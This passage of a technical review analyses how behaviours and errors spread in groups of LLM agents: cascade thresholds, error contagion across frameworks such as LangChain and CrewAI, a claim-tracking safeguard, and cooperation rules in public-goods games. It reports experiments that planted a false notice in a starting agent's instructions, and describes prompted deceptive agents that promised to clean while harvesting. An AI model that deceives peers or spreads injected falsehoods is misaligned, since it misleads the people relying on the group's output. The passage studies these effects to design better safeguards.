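where C(k − 1, m) counts the ways to choose m of the k − 1 contacts. This is a self-consistency equation: q has to equal the value that the network would produce if every contact had shared with probability q. A similar average over all k contacts then gives the final share of agents who have shared the post. The theory assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to each other, which is true of these artificial networks but not of most real ones.

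The equation can have several solutions, and the cascade stops at the smallest. Suppose that every agent has four contacts and shares the post only once at least two of them have. Then A = 3q² − 2q³. If 10% of agents are seeds, the equation has three solutions, q = 1/6, 1/3 and 1. Before the seeds act, q is 0. Putting 0 into the right-hand side gives 0.1, putting in 0.1 gives 0.125, and the values keep rising towards 1/6. They can't pass 1/6 because the right-hand side increases with q, so any value below 1/6 produces another value below 1/6. About 22% of the agents end up sharing the post. The larger solutions describe states that would sustain themselves, but a cascade starting from the seeds never reaches them.

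If the seeds make up 12% of the agents instead, the two smaller solutions no longer exist and everyone shares the post. The tipping point is 1/9, or about 11%, where those two solutions merge and disappear. We can therefore use mean-field theory to calculate the threshold without running any cascades.

For the real response functions, Baumann and Starnini compared the theory with simulations that drew decisions from f(m, k) and with full simulations that called the model for every decision. The three sets of results matched closely, including on where cascades tipped. On the sparse network, for example, the gun post jumped to about 73% of the agents from a seed of 1.6%, while the other posts spread gradually as the seed grew.

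The post about defunding the police was a partial exception. It spread slightly earlier among live agents than their measured responses predicted, even though the measurements and the full simulations used the same prompts. Sampling error in a few important responses or an unnoticed difference between the two sets of model calls could explain this.

### What averaging gets wrong

Measuring one response function for all agents would need far fewer queries. To test this, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over every number of contacts that occurs in the network, which gave a single function of the fraction of contacts who have shared. The table shows the seed size that the mean-field theory predicts each post needs to reach half the agents.

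| Post | Denser random network: full response | Denser random network: averaged response | Hub network: full response | Hub network: averaged response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 10.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 1% or less |
| Stop migration | 21.1% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 1% or less |
| Defund the police | 13.5% | 11.3% | 9.9% | 1% or less |
| Right to own a gun | 5.8% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 1% or less |

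The averaged response makes all these groups look easier to tip than they are. The error is largest on the hub network because the average gives each number of contacts equal weight, however many agents have it. Agents with ten or more contacts are only 11% of that network but account for 94% of the weight. The average therefore describes a hub, which needs a smaller fraction of its contacts to share, and the prediction treats every agent as a hub.

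That is a crude way to average, and it exaggerates the problem. Weighting each number of contacts by how many agents have it reduced the error in the predicted final share from 14.0 to 9.0 percentage points, averaged over all posts, networks and seed sizes. Weighting by how often links lead to agents with that number reduced it to 7.6 points. Both weightings increased the error in three of the twelve combinations of post and network.

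Predictions from a measurement in one large group were worse still in nearly every case. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. When they matched responses by the fraction of contacts sharing, every post spread widely from a seed of 0.5%, because even one contact out of three is a large fraction. The posts hardly spread beyond the seeds when they matched by the number of contacts sharing, because most agents have fewer contacts than the number that an agent with 155 contacts requires.

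Errors in the response matter most near the tipping point, where small changes set off further ones. Suppose that each extra agent who shares leads to another g sharing, on average. Those agents lead to another g² and so on, so the total effect is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g).

In the example with four contacts per agent, this total is about 1.5 with a 5% seed and 4 with a 10% seed, and it grows without limit as the seed approaches 11%. An error that barely changes a small cascade can therefore determine whether a larger one takes over the network.

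It would be convenient to correct the averaged prediction by a factor that depends only on the network. To a first approximation, the error in the final share of agents is

Σ W(m, k) × [F(m, k) − F̄(m, k)],

where F̄ comes from the averaged response and the sum covers every combination of m and k. The weight W is high for situations that agents often meet during the cascade, and it includes the amplification near the tipping point. The network strongly affects the weights, but the difference in brackets depends on how agents respond to the particular post.

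The averaged response underestimates the spread of some posts and overestimates that of others. On the sparse network, it gives an agent a 0.45 probability of sharing the gun post when one of its three contacts shares it, but the measured probability is 0.82. The averaged prediction therefore misses a cascade that takes over most of the network, while it overestimates the spread of the other three posts. On the denser network, the responses to three posts differed from the average by almost the same amount overall, but the errors in the final share were 3.7, 7.3 and 11.3 points, so no single correction for that network could be right for all three.

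Unequal numbers of contacts are still a warning sign that averaging them may cause error. If every agent has the same number, averaging changes nothing and the error is zero. When Baumann and Starnini rewired such a network to make the numbers more unequal, the error grew for all four posts.

### What more realistic agents would require

The close match between the predictions and the full simulations is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents had no memory, and each answered yes or no to a prompt in which only m and k changed, so measuring f for every m and k captured everything that could affect a decision. Baumann and Starnini say that agreement was to be expected. The more useful result is that predictions failed when the measurement left out the number of contacts, even for agents this simple. The study used only one model and one prompt, and another wording could give different thresholds.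 When the model declined to take a position five times in a row, the program chose yes or no at random, so some responses near one half may reflect refusals instead of indecision.

The formula for repeated exposure would fail if agents remembered their earlier answers. Suppose that agents share with probability 0.3 at each of three requests. If the decisions are independent, 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the agents end up sharing. But if each agent repeats its first answer, only 30% do. Measuring with a fresh prompt each time would give 0.3 in both cases. Fixed personas can cause the same error without memory, if 30% of the agents have a persona that makes them always share and the rest have one that makes them never share.

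The researcher could measure an agent's response to each possible history, as Flint and colleagues did, but the number of histories grows quickly with the length of the memory. Extending the memory in their game from five encounters to ten would raise the number of histories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. Reading token probabilities keeps the compute needed for each history low, but is harder when an agent writes free text before it acts.

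An agent with tools also responds to what the tools return, which may depend on what other agents have done to a shared file or database. A file system has too many possible states to list, so the researcher has to choose which features to record. As with any causal abstraction, the researcher can test that choice by changing a feature that was left out and checking whether the agent responds differently.

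If a group mixes models, the researcher needs a response function for each model, and possibly for each combination of sender and receiver if agents react differently to messages from different models. The researcher also needs to know which positions in the network each model occupies. Averaging over models could give the wrong threshold in the same way as averaging over numbers of contacts, especially if one model runs most of the hubs.

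Adaptation is harder to handle because it changes the response function. An agent that saves lessons from past tasks, rewrites its own instructions or receives further training may respond differently at the end of a run than at the start. The researcher would have to measure how experience changes the response, or repeat the measurement during the run. The network can also change, and agents may gain more contacts than the original measurement covered.

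In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) dealt with some of this complexity by fitting the response to the behaviour of whole groups. They ran more than 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents with different personas, which discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent sent written messages giving its position and a reason, and the program labelled its connections as friendly or unfriendly. The fitted model gives each agent its own leaning and a pull from each of its contacts, much like the bias and majority force above. It predicted the agents' opinions on new questions better than standard alternatives did, and it also worked on new kinds of network.

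This approach can cover personas and free text without a list of every possible message, but the researcher has to run some groups before predicting any. It also brings back the problem of separating influence from common causes. In the fitted model, agents with the correct answer to a mathematics problem have the strongest pull on others. Their messages may be more persuasive, but agents reconsider the problem every round, and some may find the right answer without help. The leaning in the model accounts for part of this, but not for an agent that improves with each attempt. El and colleagues could separate persuasion from independent improvement by giving some agents the same number of attempts without messages.

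## Where to intervene when errors spread between agents

A designer who knows a group's tipping point still has to decide what to change. An intervention point is a variable that the designer can set in practice, that moves the collective outcome in a known direction when changed, and that can be set without altering the system's other causal relations. The first two conditions reflect an old philosophical idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, that causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects". The third matters for prediction, because measurements made before a change only apply afterwards if the rest of the system still works the same way.

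The variable most strongly correlated with failure can fail all three tests. Suppose the best predictor of a false final report is the number of agents that repeat the false claim in the last round. The designer cannot set that number directly, because it results from everything the agents did earlier. Deleting the repetitions may not change the report, because the agent writing it has already read the claim. Telling the agents never to repeat each other's claims would also stop true claims from spreading.

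Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, disabled one agent's role in a workflow and then tried to identify that agent from the outputs. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was correct only 43% of the time. Their method, REPA, first subtracts the change each agent inherited from the agents it reads, and it identified the disabled agent 77% of the time.

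### When a small error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false claim spreads through a group. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Let β be the chance that reading one agent with the error passes it on, and δ the chance that an agent with the error drops it before the next round. The communication matrix A has an entry aᵢⱼ for each pair of agents, which is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 if not. Then

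sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))].

The first term covers agents that already had the error and kept it, and the second covers agents that did not have it but adopted it from at least one agent they read.

While the error is still rare, all the probabilities are small and their products are negligible, so the square bracket is roughly β Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t). If every agent reads d others and has the same small probability s, its probability in the next round is about

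s (1 − δ + βd).

The error therefore grows if βd is greater than δ. In an uneven network, d gives way to ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, which is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step in the long run. The general condition for early growth is

βρ(A) > δ.

Epidemiologists use the same condition for diseases, and *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) writes it as β/δ > 1/ρ(A).

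Suppose β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. In a fully connected group of n agents, each agent reads n − 1 others, so ρ(A) = n − 1 and errors grow if 0.1(n − 1) > 0.3. The two sides are equal with four agents, and with five the error grows by about 10% per round at first. If each agent reads only two others, ρ(A) is 2 however large the group is, and the error shrinks by 10% per round.

In the full equation, a growing error levels off before it takes over the whole group, at about 22% of agents in the group of five and 58% in a fully connected group of ten. The equation works with averages, so it leaves out the chance that an error dies out early by luck. According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014), the threshold of the exact random process can be higher than 1/ρ(A) but never lower.

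### Checking, copying and links

A designer can change any of the three terms in the condition. Better checking raises δ, less copying lowers β, and fewer links lower ρ(A). In the group of ten, βρ(A) is 0.9 and δ is 0.3, so changing one term alone would stop the growth only if it changed by a factor of more than three. Smaller changes can work in combination. If the designer halves β and has each agent read five others, βρ(A) falls to 0.25, which is below δ, and the error dies out.

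Unlike the other two interventions, checking claims that agents have already adopted has a limit, because it raises δ, a probability that cannot exceed 1. If βρ(A) is above 1, agents catch the error again faster than they can drop it. Checking claims before using them then works better, because it lowers β.

A prompt can easily make agents copy each other less, but it can also make them reject true claims. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told small models how many of their ten peers accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. Agents became more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast when about three expert peers accepted it, or about nine if the peers were unreliable. Agents with a sceptical persona never accepted a forecast, however plausible it was or however many peers endorsed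 it.

The same experiment conflicts with the model's assumption that β is constant. The chance of accepting a forecast followed an S-shaped curve as endorsements increased, so several endorsements together had a large effect even though one alone had little. The arrangement of links therefore matters as well as their number. In simulated groups of 30 agents, a claim reached 67% of agents when neighbours tended to share neighbours, but 43% when the same number of links ran mostly at random. The growth condition would not predict this difference, since ρ(A) is no higher in the clustered network than in the mostly random one.

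Cutting links also removes the means of correcting errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), agents that worked without contact showed no error correction. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate how the need for enough links to make agents reliable can conflict with the need to limit the spread of errors. In their example, each of 32 agents takes a majority vote over its own judgement and those of the agents it reads. If every judgement is independent and right 65% of the time, an agent has to read at least 16 others to be right 90% of the time. If an agent with an error causes 0.04 new errors per link before it corrects itself, errors die out when each agent reads fewer than 25 others, which leaves a workable range of 16 to 24. At 0.08 per link, the limit is 12.5, and no network meets both requirements.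 If models shared mistakes, the range would be narrower because each extra opinion would add less.

Sparse networks have other drawbacks. Passaro and colleagues found that giving each agent only four partners slowed agreement on a convention by up to twelve times and made some groups easier to tip.

### Where and when the error enters

Xie and colleagues tested six common frameworks for building groups of agents. In LangChain and MetaGPT, each agent passes its work to the next. LangGraph and CrewAI connect workers through a supervisor, and in AutoGen and CAMEL every agent sees the whole conversation. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five frameworks, every agent relied on the notice by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89% did. Some of the groups had a reviewer, but a reviewer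 can catch such a notice only if it can check whether the notice is current.

In the two frameworks with a supervisor, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor's central position in the network, but position alone doesn't explain such a large difference. In a group of four with the same β on every link, the growth equation predicts that an error at the supervisor has only √3 (about 1.7) times the early effect of an error at a worker. The measured ratios were about 6 and 10. Workers probably accept what the supervisor says far more readily than it accepts what they say, so the supervisor's inputs are the better place to check.

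Inputs that all agents share also deserve care. Yu and colleagues put false information into six kinds of workflow running on three Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the information was in the shared task input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Xie and colleagues report that correcting an error at message 2, 4 or 6 left 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 "polluted rounds" respectively, and conclude that errors become harder to reverse over time. But they count the faulty material produced before the correction, which has to increase with the delay. To show that late corrections work less well, they would have to measure how many agents still held the error after the correction.

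### Tracking where claims came from

Designers often can't change how a framework connects its agents, so Xie and colleagues built a layer that acts only on the messages. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass through. Claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite. For the rest, the lightest mode only labels them as uncertain, the balanced mode verifies those that come from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies all of them.

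The researchers tested the layer on three frameworks by inserting false claims into the messages. The table compares the layer with having each agent review its own messages.

| Method | Final results free of the error | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 |
| Tracking, lightest mode | 89% | 21,227 |
| Tracking, balanced mode | 93% | 30,844 |
| Tracking, strict mode | 94% | 57,610 |

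The lightest mode provided most of the benefit, and the strict mode cost nearly three times as much for five more percentage points. The strict mode depended on its blocking step. In a separate test without that step, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection.

A cruder safeguard, which replaced whole messages with a placeholder if they seemed unsafe, shows why the third test for an intervention point matters. It kept the error out of 79% of results, but only 11% of results were both error-free and usable, because it also removed information that other agents needed. Tracking single claims left 88% to 93% of results error-free and usable.

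Xie and colleagues also fitted their model to runs with and without the layer. In LangGraph, the strict mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the final share of agents with the error fell from 80% to 4%. The layer was also meant to raise δ by prompting corrections, but the fitted δ fell from 0.08 to zero. This decrease is probably not real, because runs in which hardly any agents pick up an error provide little data on how often agents drop one.

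With δ at zero, βρ(A) was still 0.07, so the condition predicted growth even under the strict mode. But at 7% per round, an error takes about ten rounds to double. The layer never brought the group below the growth threshold, but it worked by making errors spread too slowly to matter before the task ended.

### When changing the links changes the copying

To estimate β and δ for different networks, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one of five agents and recorded which agents' messages contained it over five rounds. They ran each network 20 times. The table adds ρ(A), which can be calculated from the published links.

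| Network | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (four agents around a hub) | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on the random links | | 82.3% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98.2% |

(With 20 runs of five agents, the final shares should be whole percentages, so 82.3% and 98.2% must come from some other calculation.)

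Suppose a designer measures β = 0.37 in the fully connected group and wants to slow errors down by switching to a star. If β stayed the same, βρ(A) would halve, from 1.48 to 0.74. With the β that Xie and colleagues fitted for the star, it falls by less than 10%, to 1.34. Cutting links would then fail the third test, because it also changes how readily agents copy.

An experiment by Baumann and Starnini provides independent evidence that agents respond this way. Agents with more contacts shared a post only after more of those contacts had shared it. If each message influences an agent less when it reads more of them, removing links will protect a group less than the growth condition predicts. Niu and colleagues prove that in an extreme case, where every sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, the condition does not depend on the number of links.

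The fitted values are too rough to show how much β really changes, because Xie and colleagues fitted two parameters to only four data points per network. The formula also treats each message as a separate chance to catch the error. If a second copy of the codeword adds little to the first, the fit will produce a lower β in dense networks even if agents respond to a single message just as they do in sparse ones. The values of δ are even less informative. Agents have no reason to drop a meaningless codeword that nothing contradicts, and once all five agents had it, the researchers counted them as having it for the rest of the run.

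An experiment by Niu and colleagues measured the opposite, a constant β, but this result came from the experiment's design. They connected six copies of grok-4.3 in networks where each agent had two, four or five neighbours, and a third of the exposed neighbours adopted a false claim in every network. The prompt stated how reliable each source was, and the model picked the more reliable one in all 420 decisions. The false claim had a stated reliability of 0.80, which was higher than that of the private source for two of the six agents. A better test would show an agent the same false message alongside zero, one or three unrelated messages and measure how often it adopts the claim.

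### Chains without loops

The chain in the table is a more serious problem for the growth condition. Xie and colleagues define the chain by four links running from the first agent to the fifth, with none leading back, so every eigenvalue of the network is zero. The condition predicts that the codeword will die out, because βρ(A) = 0 is less than δ = 0.005, yet the codeword reached 92% of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT also pass information only forwards, so ρ(A) is zero for them too.

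The prediction is correct in the very long run. Once the first agent drops the codeword, no other agent can give it back, so the codeword eventually disappears from the front of the chain and then from the rest. But when δ is 0.005, the first agent's probability of still having the codeword takes about 139 rounds to fall by half, and the experiment lasted five rounds.

An eigenvalue describes growth that continues round after round, which requires a loop. It does not capture the damage in a chain, where an error can pass through every agent once. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, a 2010 paper on epidemic thresholds, states the eigenvalue rule for networks in which every contact runs both ways. In those networks, a single link forms a loop and makes ρ(A) at least 1, so this problem cannot arise. Mathematicians use the term "non-normal" for networks in which a disturbance can grow before it fades,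 and *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in directed networks* (2024) notes that one-way networks without loops are the extreme case.

The full equation handles the chain without difficulty. If the first agent starts with the codeword and β is 0.92, the second agent has it after one round with probability 0.92, and the fifth has it after four rounds with probability 0.92⁴ = 0.72. On average, about 94% of the agents have it by then. A designer with a short workflow can therefore run the equation for the actual number of rounds and skip the eigenvalue. (The published fit is less natural. It gives all five agents the same starting probability, although the codeword must have started with the first agent, since from anywhere else it could have reached at most 80% of the chain.)

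REPA uses the same idea. Yu and colleagues measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input does, and collect these responses in a matrix W. In a workflow without loops, they then add up the effects along every path:

I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ,

where I stands for the starting error and L is the number of links in the longest path. The sum is finite, so it requires no assumption about the long run, and they treat feedback between agents as extra steps. The predicted effects of errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a model that went straight from the input to the final output. The sizes of the effects were harder to predict, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct model.

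In a chain, removing any one link protects every agent after it, but also stops the work. Reducing copying has a compounding effect because an error must be copied at every step to reach the end. Lowering β from 0.92 to 0.56 would cut the fifth agent's chance of having the codeword after four rounds from 72% to about 10%. A check between two agents protects every agent after it, so placing it early protects more agents, though a later check can also catch mistakes made along the way.

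The mistakes that later agents add can matter more than the original one. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026), agents updated a set of numbers over twelve steps. An eigenvalue measure ranked the chain as the most stable of three networks, but the chain accumulated an error of 2,094, compared with 1,184 for a star and 1,241 for a fully connected group. Each agent in the chain added a small error of its own and passed the total on. The other two networks had four agents working on every step and combined their answers, which evens out individual errors. They also used at least four times as many model calls, so a fairer comparison would give the chain four attempts at each step.

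## Protocol rules that change cooperation

Agents that pass on errors usually share a goal, but in a social dilemma their goals conflict. Each agent gains by taking advantage of the others, yet they all end up worse off if everyone does. Catching errors doesn't help, because an agent that takes advantage of others isn't making one, so a designer has to change the rules of interaction. The designer can let agents see each other's actions, talk, punish each other or build reputations. Other options are to hide when the interaction will end or to add a few agents that always cooperate. Researchers have tried all of these on LLM agents, and most increased cooperation in some experiments but had no effect or reduced it in others.

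### Public goods and common pools

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the public-goods game described earlier. Ten agents start with 10 tokens each, and the program triples whatever they contribute to a shared pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows to 300 and each agent gets 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If nine agents contribute everything and the tenth contributes nothing, the pot grows to 270 and each agent gets 27, but the tenth also keeps its original 10 and ends with 37. A contributed token returns only 3/10 = 0.3 tokens to the agent that gave it, so in a single round an agent always ends with more tokens by keeping its own.

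In a common-pool game, agents take from a shared stock instead. Work with LLM agents started with GovSim, a benchmark introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish they leave double each month up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100. If each catches 12, 40 remain and grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Each has then caught 32 tons in total, compared with 120 over a year at 10 tons a month.

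GovSim's agents see each other's catches and then talk, which reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined groups running on GPT-4o, the best model, the resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8 of 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. Piatti and colleagues set the rules themselves, but later researchers let agents punish each other, vote on norms and write binding laws.

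### Main effects and interactions

A factorial experiment tests several rules at once by running every combination of their settings. A rule's main effect is its average effect across all settings of the other rules. An interaction between two rules is how much the effect of one changes with the setting of the other.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran groups of four Gemma 3 12B agents. In each round, an agent could harvest apples for itself or clean up waste. The apples stop growing unless agents clean up the waste. The table shows what one newcomer earned per round among three agents whose prompts made them benevolent.

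| Newcomer | Without messages | With messages | Effect of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.03 | 1.50 | −2.53 |
| Deceptive | 3.76 | 7.13 | +3.37 |

The main effect of messages on the newcomer's earnings is the average of the last column, +0.42, which is far from the effect on either newcomer. The interaction is the difference between the two values in that column, 5.90. Across the groups in the study, deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. Benevolent and neutral agents cleaned more often when messages were allowed.

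Interactions between rules take more data to measure than main effects. In a design with two rules, each on or off, and n runs per combination, a main effect has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The interaction has a standard error of 2σ/√n, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many runs. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 combinations of communication rules and starting resources, each run once. One run per combination can be enough to estimate main effects, but without repeats it is hard to tell complicated interactions from chance.

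A setting with no main effect can still change how individual models behave. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested 360 combinations of settings on the Qwen 2.5 family. Switching the prompt from cooperative to competitive wording made no average difference to contributions, but it raised contributions from small models and lowered them from large ones.

### A standard for reliable effects

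A designer can rely on a protocol rule if its effect keeps the same direction and a useful size across models, group sizes, wordings and mixes of agents. The designer has to choose the smallest useful size before running the experiment, because with enough runs even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. The designer also needs to know the effect in each condition, not just the average. For example, a rule that raises cooperation by 30 points in each of three models and lowers it by 20 in a fourth has an average effect of 17.5 points, but it would harm anyone using the fourth model.

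*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) applies a similar standard to twelve open-weight models in five kinds of game. A finding counts as robust if, for at least three model families, it keeps the direction seen in people in at least 80% of variants of the set-up. It must also not reverse when the payoffs are changed so that they no longer reward the familiar result. No finding about cooperation met this standard. The only finding that did was that groups form naming conventions. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points, an extreme case of the sensitivity to wording seen earlier.

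### Fixed cooperators and visible contributions

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in their public-goods game. Groups of ten contained zero, one or two fixed cooperators, agents run by ordinary code that contributed everything in every round. The other agents saw either each member's contribution or only the average. Their prompts said the game would either last exactly ten rounds or continue indefinitely. Three sessions of each of the 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations gave 108 in total.

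In the reference condition, the share of wealth that ordinary agents contributed fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. One fixed cooperator raised this trend by 2.9 points, which almost stopped the decline, and two raised it by 4.3 points, so contributions grew. Making contributions visible raised the trend by 3.1 points. Gemini's trend was 4.4 points higher than DeepSeek's, while GPT-4.1 started with the highest contributions and reduced them fastest. Hu and colleagues report no separate effect of knowing the end date.

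These figures may be changes from a single reference condition, which used DeepSeek, rather than averages over all the models. The formula printed for the analysis includes every interaction, and each coefficient in such a statistical model describes a change from the reference condition.

The game is also less of a dilemma than it looks, because agents carry their money over from round to round. If nine agents always contribute everything, a tenth that keeps its money for two rounds has 37 tokens after the first. The others have 27 each, so the tenth agent ends the second round with 37 + 9 × 27 × 0.3 = 109.9. If it instead contributes everything in the first round and nothing in the second, it has 30 tokens and then 30 + 9 × 30 × 0.3 = 111. It ends with more because its contribution makes the others richer, and they put that money back into the pot. Even if the others contribute only 55%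 each time, roughly where the agents started, a selfish agent earns most by contributing everything until the last two rounds. Agents may therefore contribute a lot in this game without putting the group's interests ahead of their own.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the other agents took advantage of the fixed cooperators, because they contributed less than they expected others to. Much of this gap may have arisen without any change in the agents' behaviour. When ordinary agents contribute 50%, two fixed cooperators raise the average among an agent's nine companions to (2 × 100 + 7 × 50) / 9 = 61%. An agent that still contributes 50% is then 11 points below that average. The reported shifts were 5 points in what agents expected and 4 points in what they contributed relative to that expectation, which add up to 9.

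Each agent then played a single round with "9 new strangers" and no fixed cooperators, to test whether cooperation outlasts the intervention. The agent kept only a summary of its beliefs. Agents from groups with fixed cooperators contributed no more than the rest, and contributions depended far more on the model than on the agent's history. Gemini still contributed generously, DeepSeek contributed about 4 of 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 contributed very little. The exception was GPT-4.1, which contributed more after games with both visible contributions and two fixed cooperators.

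Hu and colleagues interpret this as compliance without any lasting change in values. The result suggests that a designer would have to keep the fixed cooperators in place. But low contributions in the last test are weak evidence about values, because in a single round a contribution can't pay off through later pots.

Three sessions per combination are enough to compare large parts of the design, such as the 54 sessions with visible contributions and the 54 without, but not to compare single combinations. Comparing two combinations involves six sessions, which can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every session in one group scores higher than every session in the other, a two-sided test gives p = 2/20 = 0.1. The exception for GPT-4.1 rests on six sessions at most. The sampling temperature was also set to zero, so repeated sessions may be nearly identical. Three different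 wordings would probably have been more informative than three repeats.

### Punishment

People contribute more to public goods when they can pay to punish those who don't. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, each of four agents could spend 1 point to take 3 from another. With this option, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the points an agent had available. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and didn't change in the two that never punished. Teo found that punishment had little effect, and that agents sometimes punished those who contributed.

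Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven agents choose each round between a group with sanctions (punishments and rewards) and a group without them. Llama 3.3 agents chose sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens. Agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, chose sanctions 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. The sanctions may not explain this difference, because the agents chose their own groups and cooperative agents may prefer groups with sanctions. Agents running on o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting chose sanctions every time but contributed only 11.1 tokens.

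All the models in that study used rewards more than punishments, whereas people in the original experiment did the opposite. A reward moved one token from one agent to another, and a punishment took three from its target. A designer who copies a human institution may therefore find that agents use it quite differently from people.

### Votes, imitation and laws

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made the common-pool game harder by not telling agents how their actions affect their payoffs. An agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is this effort multiplied by the stock and a fixed efficiency. The agents can punish each other, see how well some of the others are doing, and vote on a norm in plain language, such as a limit on fishing. The researchers removed the last two features separately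 and together. The table shows the average number of rounds groups survived, out of a maximum of 50.

| | No vote | Vote on a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't see others' success | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Agents can see others' success | 17.6 | 23.0 |

(The last figure follows from the published average of 20.98, assuming that it covers all four conditions equally, as the reported test statistics imply.)

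The main effect of the vote is a gain of 8.2 rounds, and that of seeing others' success is a loss of 1.4. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate whoever is currently doing well, and in a fishery that can be whoever is overfishing. But the vote did not help every model. With the vote alone, groups running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

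Altruistic prompts did not always help in the same study. When fish grew back slowly, groups of larger models survived longer if they started with altruistic norms, but groups of smaller models failed early whatever their norms. When fish were plentiful, altruistic agents on smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved. Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment only in simulations of agents that follow simple formulas. Cooperation then collapsed, but this does not show what LLM agents would do.

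*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extended GovSim so that agents could write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under the results. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all twelve rounds without starvation was higher with lawmaking (75%) than without it (52.5%), but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.21). The share rose in five of the eight models and fell in one. When the lake could not feed everyone, almost no group succeeded with or without laws.

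### Unknown end dates

If selfish agents know which round is the last, they will defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. Expecting that, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Hiding which round is last prevents this reasoning, because it has to start from a known final round.

Teo found that this raised contributions by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens out of 20, but only in the instruction-tuned version of the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Backward reasoning can't explain the gain, since that model kept contributing even when the prompt announced the final round. Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in which agents defected in the last round, so a known end date may reduce cooperation more in more capable models.

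### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms on the same six models and four dilemmas, with each agent told to maximise its own points. One of the dilemmas was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets 0.

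With repetition, the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see each other's record. A mediator is a program that plays for every agent that delegates its decision to it, and it can cooperate if everyone has delegated and defect otherwise. A contract changes the payoffs. If each agent promises to give the other 2 points whenever it defects, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each agent therefore earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

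The agents proposed mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs over the four games, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when all agents defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate.

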